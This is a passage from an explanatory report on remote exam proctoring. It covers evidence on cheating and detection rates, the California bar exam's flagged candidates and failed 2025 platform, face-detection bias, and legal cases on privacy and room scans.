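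Few of the surveys recorded whether the exams had proctors. In one that did, 39.8% of 83 unproctored students admitted to searching the web during an exam, compared with 8.5% of 82 proctored students. This is some of the most direct evidence for deterrence, but it comes from one small survey of volunteers, and students who had cheated under a camera may have been more reluctant to admit it.

Times Higher Education's *Levels of cheating in online exams soaring, say invigilators* (2022) reports an analysis of 3 million tests on the platform of ProctorU, a proctoring company. The company confirmed breaches of the rules in 6.6% of tests in 2021, up from 3.9% in 2020 and 0.5% in the 15 months before the pandemic. These were cases with clear evidence, such as forbidden books, another person in the room or an attempt to sit the test for a classmate.

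Neither source gives a detection rate. The surveys don't record how many cheaters a proctor caught, and ProctorU can't count those it missed. If its confirmations were all correct, a breach rate of 6.6% could mean that candidates cheated on 13% of tests and proctors caught half of those cases, or that they cheated on 66% and proctors caught a tenth. Dividing 6.6% by the surveys' 54.7% wouldn't give the detection rate, because the first figure is a share of tests and the second is the share of students who had ever cheated.

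The rise in breaches is ambiguous for the same reason. ProctorU's customers changed greatly during the pandemic, and its staff may have reviewed more sessions after the company dropped fully automated flagging in May 2021. The figures do show that deterrence was incomplete. ProctorU's founder, Jarrod Morgan, was concerned that so many students broke the rules even though they knew someone was watching.

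### Score comparisons since AI assistants arrived

Most of this evidence predates capable AI assistants. *Cheat sites and artificial intelligence usage in online introductory physics courses* (2023) provides early evidence of their use, which may still have been limited. Students scored about 29 points lower in supervised campus exams than in online ones. They estimated their AI use during the online exams at only 8% on average, and their internet use at 23%.

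A much larger dataset comes from ALEKS, a mathematics placement test that more than 400 American institutions use. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12.2 million response times from the test. It compared word problems, which a student can easily paste into a chatbot, with problems that require manipulating a graph on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, unproctored students became 11.6% faster on word problems relative to graph problems, while proctored students showed no such change.

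The answers changed too. On a smaller set of randomly assigned questions, the odds of solving a word problem, relative to a graph problem, rose by 85% without proctoring and fell by 25% with it. Rismanchian and colleagues did not observe AI use directly, and four of the five work for the company that owns ALEKS, but it is hard to think of an explanation other than AI use that fits both results. The proctored exams took place in a campus test centre with human supervisors, so the study shows that in-person supervision can keep AI out of an exam but does not show whether a webcam can.

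A case at Brown University shows how poorly unsupervised exam scores can now measure what students know. In spring 2026, an economics professor gave a take-home midterm and then a supervised final. Topaz and Bahl (2026) found in *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* that the average among the 59 students who took both fell from 95.7 to 48.8. The correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.06, compared with 0.59 between unproctored and proctored scores in a large study from before the public had modern AI assistants.

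Topaz and Bahl simulated classes in which the final was harder, students were more anxious and the take-home format gave everyone a legitimate advantage. The simulations almost never reproduced the Brown scores as long as both exams measured the same ability. The exams would measure different abilities if students used AI on the midterm, but also if the final tested quite different material, so the scores alone can't prove cheating. Another 27 students dropped the course or skipped the final after the professor announced that it would be supervised.

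Recent comparisons that involve remote proctoring provide weaker evidence. *Exam Proctoring in Online Business Education* (Wuthisatian and Thanetsunthorn, 2025) compared two sections of an online MBA course and found lower scores in the proctored one. Proctorio's *Reclaiming Assessment Validity in the Age of Online Learning* describes an instructor at two California colleges whose online quiz scores in early 2026 were almost all near-perfect. The scores spread out after he introduced Proctorio partway through the term. This suggests that a camera can still deter some students who have AI within reach, but the account is a vendor's description of its own customer, and the later quizzes may have differed from the earlier ones in other ways.

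### How deterrence can wear off

An AI assistant can make cheating worthwhile even if proctoring stays the same. Suppose that a candidate gains 20 units by cheating and loses 100 if caught. Finding a knowledgeable human helper subtracts 15 units from the gain, so a perceived risk of just over 5% is enough to deter the candidate. Using an AI assistant subtracts only 1, so the perceived risk has to exceed 19%. A candidate who puts the risk at 10% would therefore cheat with an AI assistant but not with a human helper.

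The perceived risk may also fall as candidates gain experience. If a system catches 10% of cheaters in each exam, a student who cheats in five exams has a 59% chance of never getting caught, and can tell friends. Someone who sits a licensing exam only once can still learn from other candidates, or from sellers of cheating tools, who have an incentive to say that detection is rare. The penalty also matters. Proctors who noticed Caveon's testers usually just gave a warning, and a candidate who expects only a warning has little to lose by cheating.

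Average scores in a high-stakes exam would do little to reveal cheating by candidates determined enough to ignore the camera. Averages mostly reflect what large numbers of candidates do, and a camera probably deters casual cheaters most. If 2% of candidates ignored it and each gained 20 points by cheating, the average would rise by only 0.4 points, but in an exam with 10,000 candidates, 200 would have inflated scores.

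An exam body could try to keep the perceived risk high by publicising the cheaters it catches. But honest candidates would also learn from this that others are cheating, and in a Turkish survey that Newton and Essex reviewed, the most common reason students gave for cheating was that their classmates did.

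## The California bar exam: flagged candidates in 2020 and failed software in 2025

The State Bar of California held three bar exams online during the pandemic. Detecting cheating was the main problem at the first, in October 2020, when software flagged more than a third of the candidates for possible violations. The State Bar offered a remote option again in February 2025, but the new vendor's platform crashed so often that the State Bar had to change the scoring.

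### From 3,190 flags to 47 violations

On 16 July 2020 the California Supreme Court told the State Bar to hold the next exam online on 5 and 6 October, using software from ExamSoft. According to the State Bar of California's *October 2020 Bar Exam FAQs* (2020), the software cut each laptop off from the internet during a session, so no proctor could watch live. It recorded video and sound, and candidates uploaded the files afterwards.

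Bloomberg Tax's *Cheating Scandal Aside, New Remote Bar Looks a Lot Like Old One* (2021) describes how the recordings were reviewed. An AI tool searched each recording for anomalies, from an absent candidate to a drink on the desk. A human proctor also reviewed the recording, and State Bar staff then decided whether to accuse the candidate. The State Bar told candidates that proctors would screen the events the AI had flagged, but ExamSoft's chief executive, Sebastian Vos, said the proctors worked without knowing what the AI had found. If the State Bar was right, the proctors could clear honest candidates but had little chance of catching a cheater the AI had missed.

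Many of the rules were only loosely connected to cheating. Candidates could not have water in the room, let a pet in or leave the camera's view outside scheduled breaks, and they had to keep their faces centred in the picture. The exam lasted nine and a half hours over two days, long enough for an honest candidate to break one of these rules by accident.

ABA Journal's *Thousands of California bar exam takers have video files flagged for review* reports that the software flagged 3,190 of the 8,920 candidates who took the exam online, figures that a State Bar manager gave at a public meeting on 4 December. News reports often gave these as over 3,000 of about 9,000. Some used a larger total because the State Bar of California counted 9,301 people who took the exam, including 381 who did not take it online.

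| Stage | Candidates | Share of online candidates | Share of flagged candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the exam online | 8,920 | 100% | – |
| Flagged | 3,190 | 35.8% | 100% |
| Received a violation notice | 432 | 4.8% | 13.5% |
| Violation confirmed by 8 January 2021 | 47 | 0.5% | 1.5% |

Reviewers cleared about 86% of the flagged candidates before the end of December, according to Bloomberg Law's *Calif. Bar Clears Thousands of Exam Takers Flagged for Cheating* (2020). The State Bar upheld 47 notices, according to a spokeswoman quoted in Bloomberg Tax's *California Bar Exam Pass Rate Spikes in First-Ever Online Test* (2021). ABA Journal's *California releases bar exam results* reports that by the same date the State Bar had declined to uphold 376, which leaves nine of the 432 notices undecided. Bloomberg Tax later put the total at 429, which would leave six.

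So the State Bar found about one in 68 flagged candidates at fault. That fraction may differ from the share of flags that correctly identified a cheater. The 47 cases included people who had left the camera's view or had food or an electronic device in the room, and some of them may not have cheated. The State Bar may also have cleared some real cheaters, because it upheld a notice only on "clear and convincing evidence" (Bloomberg Law, *Ninety Percent of Suspected Cheaters Cleared by California Bar*, 2020). The figures also don't show how many of the 5,730 candidates without a flag cheated.

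Amy Nuñez, the State Bar's director of admissions, said that the number of flags was "not alarming" given the number of candidates. That is reasonable if flags are used only to choose which recordings reviewers watch. The State Bar dropped 2,758 cases without accusing the candidate, and Nuñez pointed out that the alternative in 2020 was to hold no exam. But reviewers had to work through thousands of recordings, and most of the accusations they made failed.

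New York also used ExamSoft that October, for 5,150 candidates. Its bar examiners investigated 13 of them, or 0.25%, and had cleared nine by February. California sent notices to 4.8% of its candidates, about 19 times New York's share. The two states probably had different rules or thresholds for opening a case, since it is unlikely that Californians cheated 19 times as often.

Pass rates are also inconclusive. California's rose from 50% in July 2019 to 60.7%, but the state's Supreme Court had lowered the passing score from 1440 to 1390 in the meantime. Texas's pass rate fell sharply when its exam went online.

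### Why most flags are wrong when cheating is rare

The human reviewers at Twente caught one of six cheaters and suspected one of 24 honest students. If reviewers performed at the same rates on an exam with 10,000 candidates, 5% of whom cheated, they would flag about 83 of the 500 cheaters (500 ÷ 6) and about 396 of the 9,500 honest candidates (9,500 ÷ 24). Only 83 of the 479 flags, about 17%, would be correct.

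| Share who cheat | Cheaters flagged | Honest candidates flagged | Share of flags that are correct | Cheaters missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17 | 413 | 4% | 83 |
| 5% | 83 | 396 | 17% | 417 |
| 10% | 167 | 375 | 31% | 833 |
| 20% | 333 | 333 | 50% | 1,667 |

The pattern is easier to see in terms of odds. With sensitivity *s*, false-positive rate *f* and base rate *b*:

correct flags ÷ false flags = [*b* ÷ (1 − *b*)] × [*s* ÷ *f*]

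At the Twente rates, *s* ÷ *f* is 4, so a flag quadruples the odds that a candidate cheated. If 5% of candidates cheat, a flag raises the odds from 1:19 to 4:19, which is only a 17% chance. If 20% cheat, it raises them from 1:4 to 4:4, which is a 50% chance.

If AI assistants raised the share of candidates who cheat from 5% to 20%, more of the exam body's flags would be correct. But reviewers would still miss five out of six cheaters, and the number of undetected cheaters would quadruple, from 417 to 1,667.

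These figures are illustrative, since each of the two rates depends on a single student. The false-positive rate matters most when cheating is rare. If 5% of candidates cheat and the sensitivity stays the same, 47% of flags would be correct at a false-positive rate of 1%, but only 8% would be correct at a rate of 10%.

We can limit the share of California's flags that were correct without knowing the software's sensitivity. Suppose 5% of the online candidates, or 446 people, cheated and the software flagged every one of them. The other 2,744 flags would be false, so at most 14% of the flags could be correct. Half of the flags could be correct only if at least 18% of the online candidates had cheated.

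Human review improved on this. The State Bar sent notices to 4.8% of candidates, almost exactly the share that reviewers with the Twente rates would flag if 5% cheated. It upheld 11% of those notices, compared with 17% in the calculation. The close match is partly luck, but it suggests the calculation is at least realistic for a licensing exam.

### What a false flag costs a future lawyer

Most of the people the software flagged never received a notice. The harm fell mainly on those who did, especially the 376 whose notices the State Bar did not uphold. The notices gave reasons such as eyes moving out of the camera's view, missing sound or an absence from the desk. Candidates had ten days to respond in writing. Two lawyers who represented candidates told the ABA Journal that some notices had no signature or date, which made it hard to know the deadline.

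Some of these accusations arose from technical problems. One candidate's laptop crashed during the first essay. He spent nearly three hours on the phone seeking help, and in December received a notice accusing him of using an electronic device. Another candidate learned that face recognition had marked him as "not present" during exams he had completed, a type of error that affects some groups more than others. The State Bar later cleared him.

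The process was also slow, with notices going out in December, two months after the exam. The State Bar at first said that candidates who challenged a finding would not receive their scores or be allowed to take the February exam until their appeals ended. After several law school deans objected, it let them register for February, but they might still have to prepare for that exam without knowing whether their October results would count.

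Under the State Bar of California's *Guidelines Governing the Interpretation and Application of Chapter 6*, revised in June 2025, a candidate who brings a challenge can wait up to 90 days for a hearing after requesting one. The panel then has 30 days to deliver its findings. The candidate may appeal to the Committee of Bar Examiners and then to the state's Supreme Court.

By late December 2020 the two lawyers had taken on 27 candidates between them. Candidates who want legal help have to pay for it themselves, and under the guidelines they cannot recover the fees even if they win. The guidelines also allow a lawyer to attend the hearing and give private advice, but not to take part. Suing for damages was also unpromising, because candidates had signed waivers before the exam.

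The most serious risk for a future lawyer may be a character inquiry. California admits only applicants it judges to have good moral character, and the State Bar warned candidates in 2020 that breaking exam rules could count against them. Under the current guidelines, a candidate who leaves the camera's view outside a break receives a zero for the session and a referral to the unit that judges character. The candidate has no right to a hearing, because the State Bar classes the violation as "indisputable". It treats a loss of video or sound the same way if the candidate's computer fell short of the minimum requirements, so a technical fault can also lead to a character inquiry.

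The State Bar has to prove its case at a hearing, but in practice candidates have to explain weeks later what they were doing at a particular moment. A lawyer from a large firm, who already practised elsewhere, found out in December that her eyes might have been out of view for too long during the October exam. Candidates could ask for a copy of the video, but a recording that doesn't show someone's eyes cannot prove where they were looking.

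In a letter published by the California Courts (2020), the state's Supreme Court supported the State Bar's plan to have ExamSoft destroy candidates' personal data as soon as possible. However, the court expected the State Bar to keep some of the data on accused candidates for longer, while it dealt with their cases.

### The February 2025 exam

After the three pandemic exams, the State Bar concluded that ExamSoft's technology could not ensure the integrity of a remote exam, according to the California State Auditor's *The February 2025 Bar Exam* (2026). The State Bar returned to in-person exams in 2022. Two years later it decided to offer a remote option again, mainly because the fund that paid for its exams was running out of money. It estimated that two hybrid exams, with some candidates at home and others in test centres, would cost about $4.4 million, compared with $8.4 million if everyone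 attended in person.

The National Conference of Bar Examiners, which had supplied the multiple-choice questions, did not allow them in remote exams. The State Bar therefore had about six months to find 200 questions elsewhere. It hired the test-preparation company Kaplan to write most of them, reused some from another exam, and had a contractor draft 29 with AI.

The State Bar chose Meazure Learning, the company behind ProctorU, to run the exam. Another vendor had offered a system with a second camera, like the one ETS uses for the TOEFL at home. The State Bar considered this too complex and saw a phone in the exam room as a security risk in itself. It also doubted that the vendor could handle so many candidates.

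Problems had already appeared in November 2024, when about 4,000 people tried the platform in a trial exam. The State Bar received roughly 200 emails about freezes, error messages and other difficulties, and eleven law school deans reported crashes and poorly informed proctors. Meazure Learning blamed the participants' computers and lack of preparation. It raised the minimum computer requirements, and about 99% of remote candidates completed a mock exam in January to check their equipment, but the State Bar did not test the company's servers again.

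On 25 and 26 February 2025, 4,231 people took the exam, 2,730 of them remotely. In a survey afterwards, 53% of respondents reported a crash, 57% a freeze and 44% an error message. Candidates who had problems may have been more likely to respond, but even if nobody who skipped the survey had a crash, about a third of all candidates did. The same kinds of failure had recurred after nearly all remote candidates had checked their equipment, so their computers were probably not the main cause. Meazure Learning told the State Bar that Amazon's servers had failed, but the State Bar found no report of an outage on Amazon's status page.

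More than two-thirds of respondents also could not copy and paste. This was a serious problem in the performance test, where candidates use a file of documents to complete a legal task. Many had written notes that they could not move into their answers, and about 400 could not open the documents at all. Nearly 1,100 said their proctor seemed untrained, and some candidates started up to 90 minutes late.

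### How the State Bar repaired the scores

The State Bar's testing expert estimated that about 36% of candidates would have passed without any adjustment. The State Bar and the Supreme Court then made four changes, which raised the pass rate to 65.3%.

| Change | Effect on the pass rate |
|---|---|
| A lower passing score, and estimated scores for missing answers | +22 points |
| The higher of two graders' marks instead of the average | +5.4 points |
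| A candidate's essay score in place of a lower performance-test score | +1.9 points |

The first row combines two changes: estimated scores for missing answers and a lower passing score. The testing expert estimated the missing scores with a model based on the candidate's performance on other questions and the difficulty of the missing one. About 9% of candidates received estimated scores for multiple-choice questions and 1% for written answers. Estimates could therefore have added at most about ten percentage points to the pass rate, and the lower passing score must have added the rest.

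In total, the changes turned about 1,240 failing results into passes. Some of these people would surely have passed an exam that worked. But the pass rate before the changes was already slightly above the roughly 34% of each February from 2022 to 2024, so many of them would probably have failed in a normal year. It is impossible to say how many, because the exam had new questions as well as technical failures. Another 78 people, who had missed large parts of the exam, retook all or part of it in person.

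### Why a working platform would not solve detection

A remote exam system has to deliver the questions, collect the answers and identify cheaters. Even if it never crashed, most of its flags would be false if it flagged a third of the candidates and few candidates cheated. Holding the exam in a test centre doesn't guarantee that the software will work, either. In February 2025, candidates in test centres used the same Meazure Learning platform as those at home.

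The 2025 exam also provides little evidence about detection. State law required the auditor to examine the contracts, the running of the exam, the AI-written questions and the costs, but not how many cheaters the proctors caught. Echelman (2026) reports in *Audit* that test-takers could at one point see other people's answers, but this known security failure was unrelated to watching candidates.

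Still, poor delivery makes detection harder. A lost connection, a silent microphone or a phone call may suggest cheating when everyone else's exam is running normally, but it is much weaker evidence when half the candidates are having technical trouble. Proctors then have to choose between accusing people whose equipment has failed and ignoring interruptions that a cheater could exploit. In 2020, California accused some candidates whose equipment had failed, even though most candidates could finish the exam.

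### The lawsuits and the return to exam halls

The remote option did not save money. The February exam cost $5.1 million, including $1.4 million that the State Bar had withheld from Meazure Learning, and refunds and fee waivers could reduce revenue by up to $5.2 million. From 2022 to 2024, the State Bar had spent an average of $7.7 million a year on two exams.

Test-takers sued Meazure Learning the same month, and the State Bar of California sued on 5 May 2025, alleging fraud, negligent misrepresentation and breach of contract. In March 2026 the State Bar added allegations, based on the company's internal messages, that Meazure Learning had privately doubted it could run the exam, according to Daily Journal's *State Bar expands lawsuit against Meazure, citing internal documents* (2026). A Los Angeles judge let the original claims proceed in April, Daily Journal's *State Bar lawsuit over troubled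 February 2025 bar exam may proceed* (2026) reports.

The State Bar of California and Meazure Learning settled in July 2026, before any court had decided whether the company misled the State Bar. According to the State Bar, Meazure agreed to pay $5.25 million and give up its claim to an unpaid $1.36 million invoice. The State Bar agreed to drop the case once it received the money.

The test-takers' proposed class action in federal court was paused for mediation, and the parties reached a preliminary settlement in August. Law360's *$1.35M Class Deal Reached Over Botched Calif. Bar Exam* reports that, under the terms the test-takers presented in September, Meazure Learning would pay $1.35 million and carry out quality checks before proctoring future bar exams. Divided equally among everyone who took the exam, the $1.35 million would be about $320 each before legal fees. The settlement needs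 the court's approval to take effect.

The July 2025 exam took place in person. The State Bar hired ExamSoft again, this time to supply software for physical sites, where its own staff and proctors could watch the room. In February 2026, without the special scoring, 30.8% of candidates passed. In May the State Bar's board recommended that California adopt a new national bar exam from July 2028. The National Conference of Bar Examiners produces that exam, so unless it changes its policy on remote testing, California candidates will keep taking the exam in person.

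## Face detection, room scans and disability: harms to honest candidates

Proctoring software wrongly marked a California bar candidate as "not present" for reasons that had little to do with his behavior. Such errors usually happen when the software looks for a face in the picture, before it analyzes behavior.

Face detection checks whether a picture contains a face. Face recognition compares that face with a stored image, such as the photo on an identity document. A detector whose training pictures include few people with dark skin may fail to find the face of a dark-skinned candidate sitting in front of the camera. It may also fail if the candidate's room is dim or lit from behind.

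If the software fails to detect a face at login, it can keep the candidate out of the exam. During the exam, it may record an absence and flag the session, or interrupt the candidate with a warning. The Christian Science Monitor's *Online exams raise concerns of racial bias in facial recognition* describes a law student, Areeb Khan, who tried to log in to a practice bar exam and got a message that the software could not identify his face because of poor lighting. Extra lamps did not help, nor did moving to the bathroom, the brightest room in his apartment. Khan suspected that his dark skin was the real reason. In *Watching the watchers* (2022), Burgess, Ginsberg and colleagues examined the software used for law exams and found that people with certain skin tones were more likely to be flagged.

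### Who gets flagged at the University of Louisville

The most detailed evidence from real exams comes from *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (Yoder-Himes, Asif and colleagues, 2022). The researchers studied 357 students at the University of Louisville in autumn 2020, using one exam from each of four large science courses. The university used Respondus Monitor, which records each student, flags events such as a missing face, and gives the instructor a low, medium or high "priority score" for review. The researchers classified skin tone from the photographs students took at the start of the exam.

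| | Darker skin | Medium skin | Lighter skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 41 | 187 | 129 |
| Flags per exam | 6.07 | 1.91 | 1.19 |
| "Missing from frame" flags per exam | 4.79 | 1.39 | 0.83 |
| Share of the exam with a face detected | 78% | 87% | 92% |
| Share of the exam under a flag | 7.6% | 3.3% | 1.6% |

Students with darker skin made up 11% of the sample but received about a third of all flags. "Missing from frame" flags account for about four-fifths of the gap in flags between darker-skinned and lighter-skinned students, which suggests that face detection is the main cause. At the measured detection rates, the software would fail to detect a darker-skinned student's face for about 40 minutes of a three-hour exam, compared with 14 minutes for a lighter-skinned student.

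Men and women received similar numbers of flags overall, but women with darker skin received 5.6 times as many as women with lighter skin. The differences among men were mostly not statistically significant, but there were only 17 darker-skinned men, so this doesn't show that the software treated them fairly. It detected their faces 81% of the time, only slightly more often than those of darker-skinned women (78%).

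To find out whether the flagged students had cheated, the researchers watched the 298 recordings still available. They saw possible cheating in 12, such as a second screen or repeated glances away from the camera, and none of those 12 students was Black. Eight had a low priority score, two a medium score and two a high score, so a third had a medium or high score, compared with 18% of all students. If the missing recordings were typical, only about 7% of students with a medium or high score showed any sign of cheating. The researchers couldn't see cheating that happened out of view, but hidden cheating is unlikely to follow skin tone this closely.

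Yoder-Himes and colleagues also looked for explanations other than bias in the software. Students with darker or medium skin were somewhat more likely to be lit from behind or from the side. Lighting direction was not related to flags across the whole sample, but it could still matter more for darker skin. The researchers recorded whether students moved out of view but not how often, so they could not rule out that some groups moved more. The darker-skinned group had only 41 students, so a few with dozens of flags could have inflated its average, although the statistical tests used ranks and did not depend on such extremes.

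The study covers one product as it worked in 2020, and the company may have improved it since. The researchers also did not find out what instructors did with the flags. The university's records showed only three cases in which the software's output supported a formal accusation, though instructors said they often handled suspected cheating informally. Human review can clear honest students, but it may add its own bias. In Duolingo's experiment with planted false flags, proctors were less likely to clear Chinese candidates than Western ones.

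### Robin Pocornie's complaint

Proctoring companies advise students with darker skin to put more light on their faces. Robin Pocornie, a Black master's student in bioinformatics at the Vrije Universiteit (VU) in Amsterdam, took her exams in 2020–21 with a lamp shining directly at her. Without it, Proctorio repeatedly displayed "face not found" or "room too dark". It also locked her out of the questions several times during an exam, and she had to log in again.

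VU denied that the software discriminated, so Pocornie took her complaint to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. The Institute's decisions are not binding, and it cannot impose fines or award damages, according to Cursor's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute*.

In December 2022 the Institute found enough evidence to presume discrimination. Its press release, *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022), gives three reasons. Both sides agreed that the software had caused Pocornie trouble, research showed that face detection generally works less well on darker skin, and Pocornie had no effective way to examine the software herself. EU case law allows a complainant in that situation to rely on general evidence. Proctorio had cited an outside investigation that cleared its software, but had not published it,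 and VU's own data did not adequately compare Pocornie with other students. The Institute gave VU ten weeks to prove that the software had not discriminated.

VU then submitted a statistical analysis of its login data. In October 2023 the Institute ruled that Pocornie had no more problems than other students, and that hers had other causes, such as a poor internet connection or her glasses. It added that Proctorio or similar software might still discriminate in other situations (Times Higher Education, *University's use of online proctor in exams 'not discriminatory'*, 2023).

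In its 2022 decision, the Institute asked whether discrimination was plausible, which research on other people's faces could help to show. In its 2023 decision, it asked instead whether this student had been worse off than her classmates. *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023), by the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom, criticises this narrower approach. The group had analysed VU's report, written by one of the university's own professors, and argued that it did not prove the software was fair.

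Bias in a detector can easily be missed when the evidence concerns one person. Suppose the camera check fails 5% of the time for most students and 15% of the time for students with dark skin. Over ten logins, a dark-skinned student would have at most one failure about 54% of the time, while 40% of the other students would have at least one. A dark-skinned student with at most one failure would therefore have a normal-looking record, despite facing three times the risk of failure at each login. Pocornie's lamp makes the comparison even harder, because login data don't include the failures it prevented.

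Pocornie did win on one point. VU took seven months to deal with her complaint, and the Institute attributed the delay to racial discrimination, according to Ad Valvas' *VU didn't discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint*. The Institute did not blame VU for failing to test the software beforehand, because the university was under pressure during the pandemic and had relied on Proctorio's assurances. An exam body buying such software now would find it harder to use that excuse.

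### Ogletree and the bedroom scan

A room scan affects every candidate, however well the software detects faces. In *Ogletree v. Cleveland State University* (2022), the US District Court for the Northern District of Ohio considered whether a public university could require one. Ogletree, a chemistry student who could not attend campus for health reasons, had objected to a syllabus rule that let proctors ask to see students' surroundings, and the professor removed the rule. But on 17 February 2021, about two hours before an exam, the university's testing service told Ogletree that a proctor would check the room after all.

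Ogletree lived with three relatives, who were all at home, and the bedroom was the only suitable place for the exam. Ogletree replied that tax documents were lying around and there was no time to put them away, but did the scan when the proctor asked. It lasted less than a minute. Other students taking the exam could see it, and the university's contractor kept a recording.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches by the government, which includes public universities. Cleveland State argued that the scan was not a search because such scans were routine, limited and not coerced. It compared them to caseworkers' visits to the homes of people on welfare, which the Supreme Court had held in 1971 were not searches. The judge disagreed, saying that people can reasonably expect privacy at home however common cameras have become. He added that the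 welfare visits were a uniform condition for receiving a benefit, whereas the university's scans depended on the professor and the proctor.

He then weighed four factors to decide whether the search was reasonable:

- The privacy interest was strong, because the scan showed the inside of a home.
- The intrusion was brief, and Ogletree could choose where to point the camera. But the short notice, the inconsistent policy and the lack of alternatives counted against the university.
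- The university had a legitimate interest in honest exams.
- It had offered little evidence that room scans protect that interest, beyond a possible deterrent effect.

The last factor shows that weak evidence on detection can matter in court. Ogletree pointed out that students did not have to stay on camera throughout the exam, so they could consult a phone or notes in another room. The judge considered the university's record of occasional scans insufficient to show that the scans were effective.

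The judge ruled for Ogletree in August 2022 and in December limited the remedy to this one student. Cleveland State could not scan Ogletree's room without express consent or a reasonable alternative (Cassulo, 2023, *Ogletree v. Cleveland State Univ*). The university appealed, and the appeal ended in December 2023. Benne, in *The Constitution and Online Exams*, reports that the decision was later vacated for procedural reasons, so it no longer has legal force. No higher court has therefore endorsed or rejected its reasoning in this case.

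Even before that, the ruling had limited reach. Above the Law's *Fourth Amendment Decision Isn't Going To Stop LSAT Or Law Schools* (2022) notes that the Fourth Amendment applies to state bar exams but not to private organisations such as the one that runs the LSAT. Donald Balasa, a lawyer for the American Association of Medical Assistants, argued in CLEAR's *Response article to remote proctoring room scan decision* that the case was too unusual to set a useful precedent. An exam body that announces its rules at registration and applies them to everyone would have a better case than Cleveland State, but it would still have to explain what the scan achieves. Benne also asks whether Ogletree consented by doing the scan, and argues that courts should ask whether a student knew they could refuse.

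### Why an Amsterdam court allowed proctoring

A Dutch appeal court had reached the opposite result on 1 June 2021, in a case about proctoring as a whole. The student council of the University of Amsterdam wanted to stop the university from using Proctorio without consent, and the court refused. *Annotatie bij Hof Amsterdam 1 juni 2021* (Eskens, 2021) contains the text of the ruling and a critical commentary.

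Under EU data protection law, a public university can process personal data without consent if this is necessary for its public task. The University of Amsterdam argued that it could not hold large exams on campus, that students would fall behind without exams, and that essays or open-book tests could not replace exams that mainly tested factual knowledge. Without supervision, students could share answers on a large scale, for instance in WhatsApp groups. The court accepted these arguments. It also rejected the students' suggestion that the software record only occasionally or blur part of the picture, because reviewers would find it harder to tell whether someone had cheated.

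The students also relied on the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. Both sides agreed that Proctorio interfered with this right, but the court held that the interference was proportionate, partly because of the pandemic. The court said the debate would be very different once online exams were no longer necessary.

The court did not approve room scans like Ogletree's. The university had first required students to film the whole room but said it now asked only for a desk scan. The students cited one later request for a full scan, which the court treated as an isolated incident.

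The courts also placed the burden of proof differently. The Ohio judge wanted evidence that room scans worked, and counted its absence against the university. The Dutch judges expected the students to show that a workable and sufficiently fraud-resistant alternative existed for every kind of exam. They accepted that proctoring was necessary because cheating was a serious risk, but that isn't evidence that the software reduces the risk much, and at Twente, Proctorio had flagged none of the planted cheaters.

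Eskens thinks the court too quickly equated a proctor in an exam hall with software that continuously monitors a student's camera, microphone, screen and keyboard in a private room. She adds that the university's argument covers only exams of factual knowledge, which should be central to few university courses. But she considers several of the students' privacy arguments weak, and doubts that a fuller analysis would have led the court to find a violation. In her view, the strongest objections may concern something other than privacy, such as discrimination against people of colour, which the ruling does not discuss.

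### Security and biometric data

The Amsterdam court was satisfied that outsiders could not easily get at the recordings, which Proctorio stored in encrypted form within the EU. On 18 June 2021, 17 days after the ruling, the security company Computest told Proctorio about a serious flaw in the software on students' own computers. Cursor's *Anti-cheating software was not secure* reports that for months the flaw could have let attackers use students' webcams and get into their e-mail, payment services and other online accounts. Proctorio fixed it within about a week, and it is not clear whether anyone had exploited it. Nine Dutch universities had used Proctorio at some point, according to a ministerial answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2022), the lower house of the Dutch parliament.

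Proctoring software needs broad access to a computer to monitor it, so a flaw can do more damage than one in an ordinary program. Candidates can't easily avoid this risk, because they would miss the exam if they didn't install the software.

In Illinois, people can sue companies that collect biometric data, including scans of face geometry, without written consent. Students there have brought such claims over online exams. It can therefore matter legally, as well as technically, whether a product only detects a face or also measures it to identify the candidate.

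### Disability and circumstances at home

Many signs that software treats as suspicious are also symptoms of a disability or ordinary ways of coping with one. Hybrid Pedagogy's *Our Bodies Encoded* notes that eye-tracking software can flag candidates who are blind or autistic, or who have nystagmus, a condition in which the eyes move involuntarily. Candidates with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) may fidget, and others read questions aloud to understand them. A candidate with tics may move or make sounds without being able to stop.

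Proctorio increases this risk by comparing each student with the group average. Someone who sits very close to the screen because of poor eyesight, or types much more slowly than others, will differ from the average without cheating. Adjusting the settings for everyone would not solve this, because software that ignores eye movements would also miss candidates reading notes beside the screen.

Assistive technology can conflict with exam security too. A lockdown browser may block a screen reader, a program that reads on-screen text aloud, along with other programs. If the exam body allows the screen reader, the candidate normally needs headphones so that the sound doesn't set off an alert, but the TOEFL at home, for example, requires candidates to remove headphones. The exam body has to agree an exception in advance and make sure the proctor knows about it.

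Toilet breaks are a harder problem because a candidate who leaves the camera's view could consult a phone. The Amsterdam court accepted a ban on toilet visits as inconvenient but necessary, and the university said it applied the same rule in exam halls. Such a ban can make the exam impossible for someone with a bowel or bladder condition. In an exam hall, an invigilator can walk the candidate to the toilet door, but a remote proctor can't. An exam body could instead split the exam into sections and not let candidates return to questions they saw before a break.

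Other problems come from the home. Candidates may share a room, have noisy neighbours or lose their connection. At Tilburg University in the Netherlands, students who didn't want a proctored exam at home could take it on campus. Univers' *Three thousand official reports and a general pardon* says students used this option 888 times because of technical trouble or a noisy house, and 538 times because of privacy.

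The same article shows how false alarms can overwhelm an exam body. Tilburg's invigilators filed 3,425 reports of possible irregularities in 2020, compared with 408 in 2019. Nicola Jägers, who chaired the law school's examination board, said the vast majority were false alarms, such as sunlight making an identity card unreadable. Some students waited a month to learn that an invigilator had reported them, and staff often advised them to register for the resit just in case. The backlog at the economics school grew so large that its board declared valid all exams still awaiting a result after a certain date. This ended the wait for honest students, but it also let anyone who had cheated on those exams keep their grade.

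Candidates may also be unable to check whether they have followed the rules. In an appeal at the Open Universiteit (2022), a Dutch distance-learning university, a student argued that the software had given her no feedback on the room scan that led the university to annul her exam. She had scanned the room the same way for an earlier exam, which the university accepted, and had taken leave from work for the annulled one.

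### Candidates who need a remote exam

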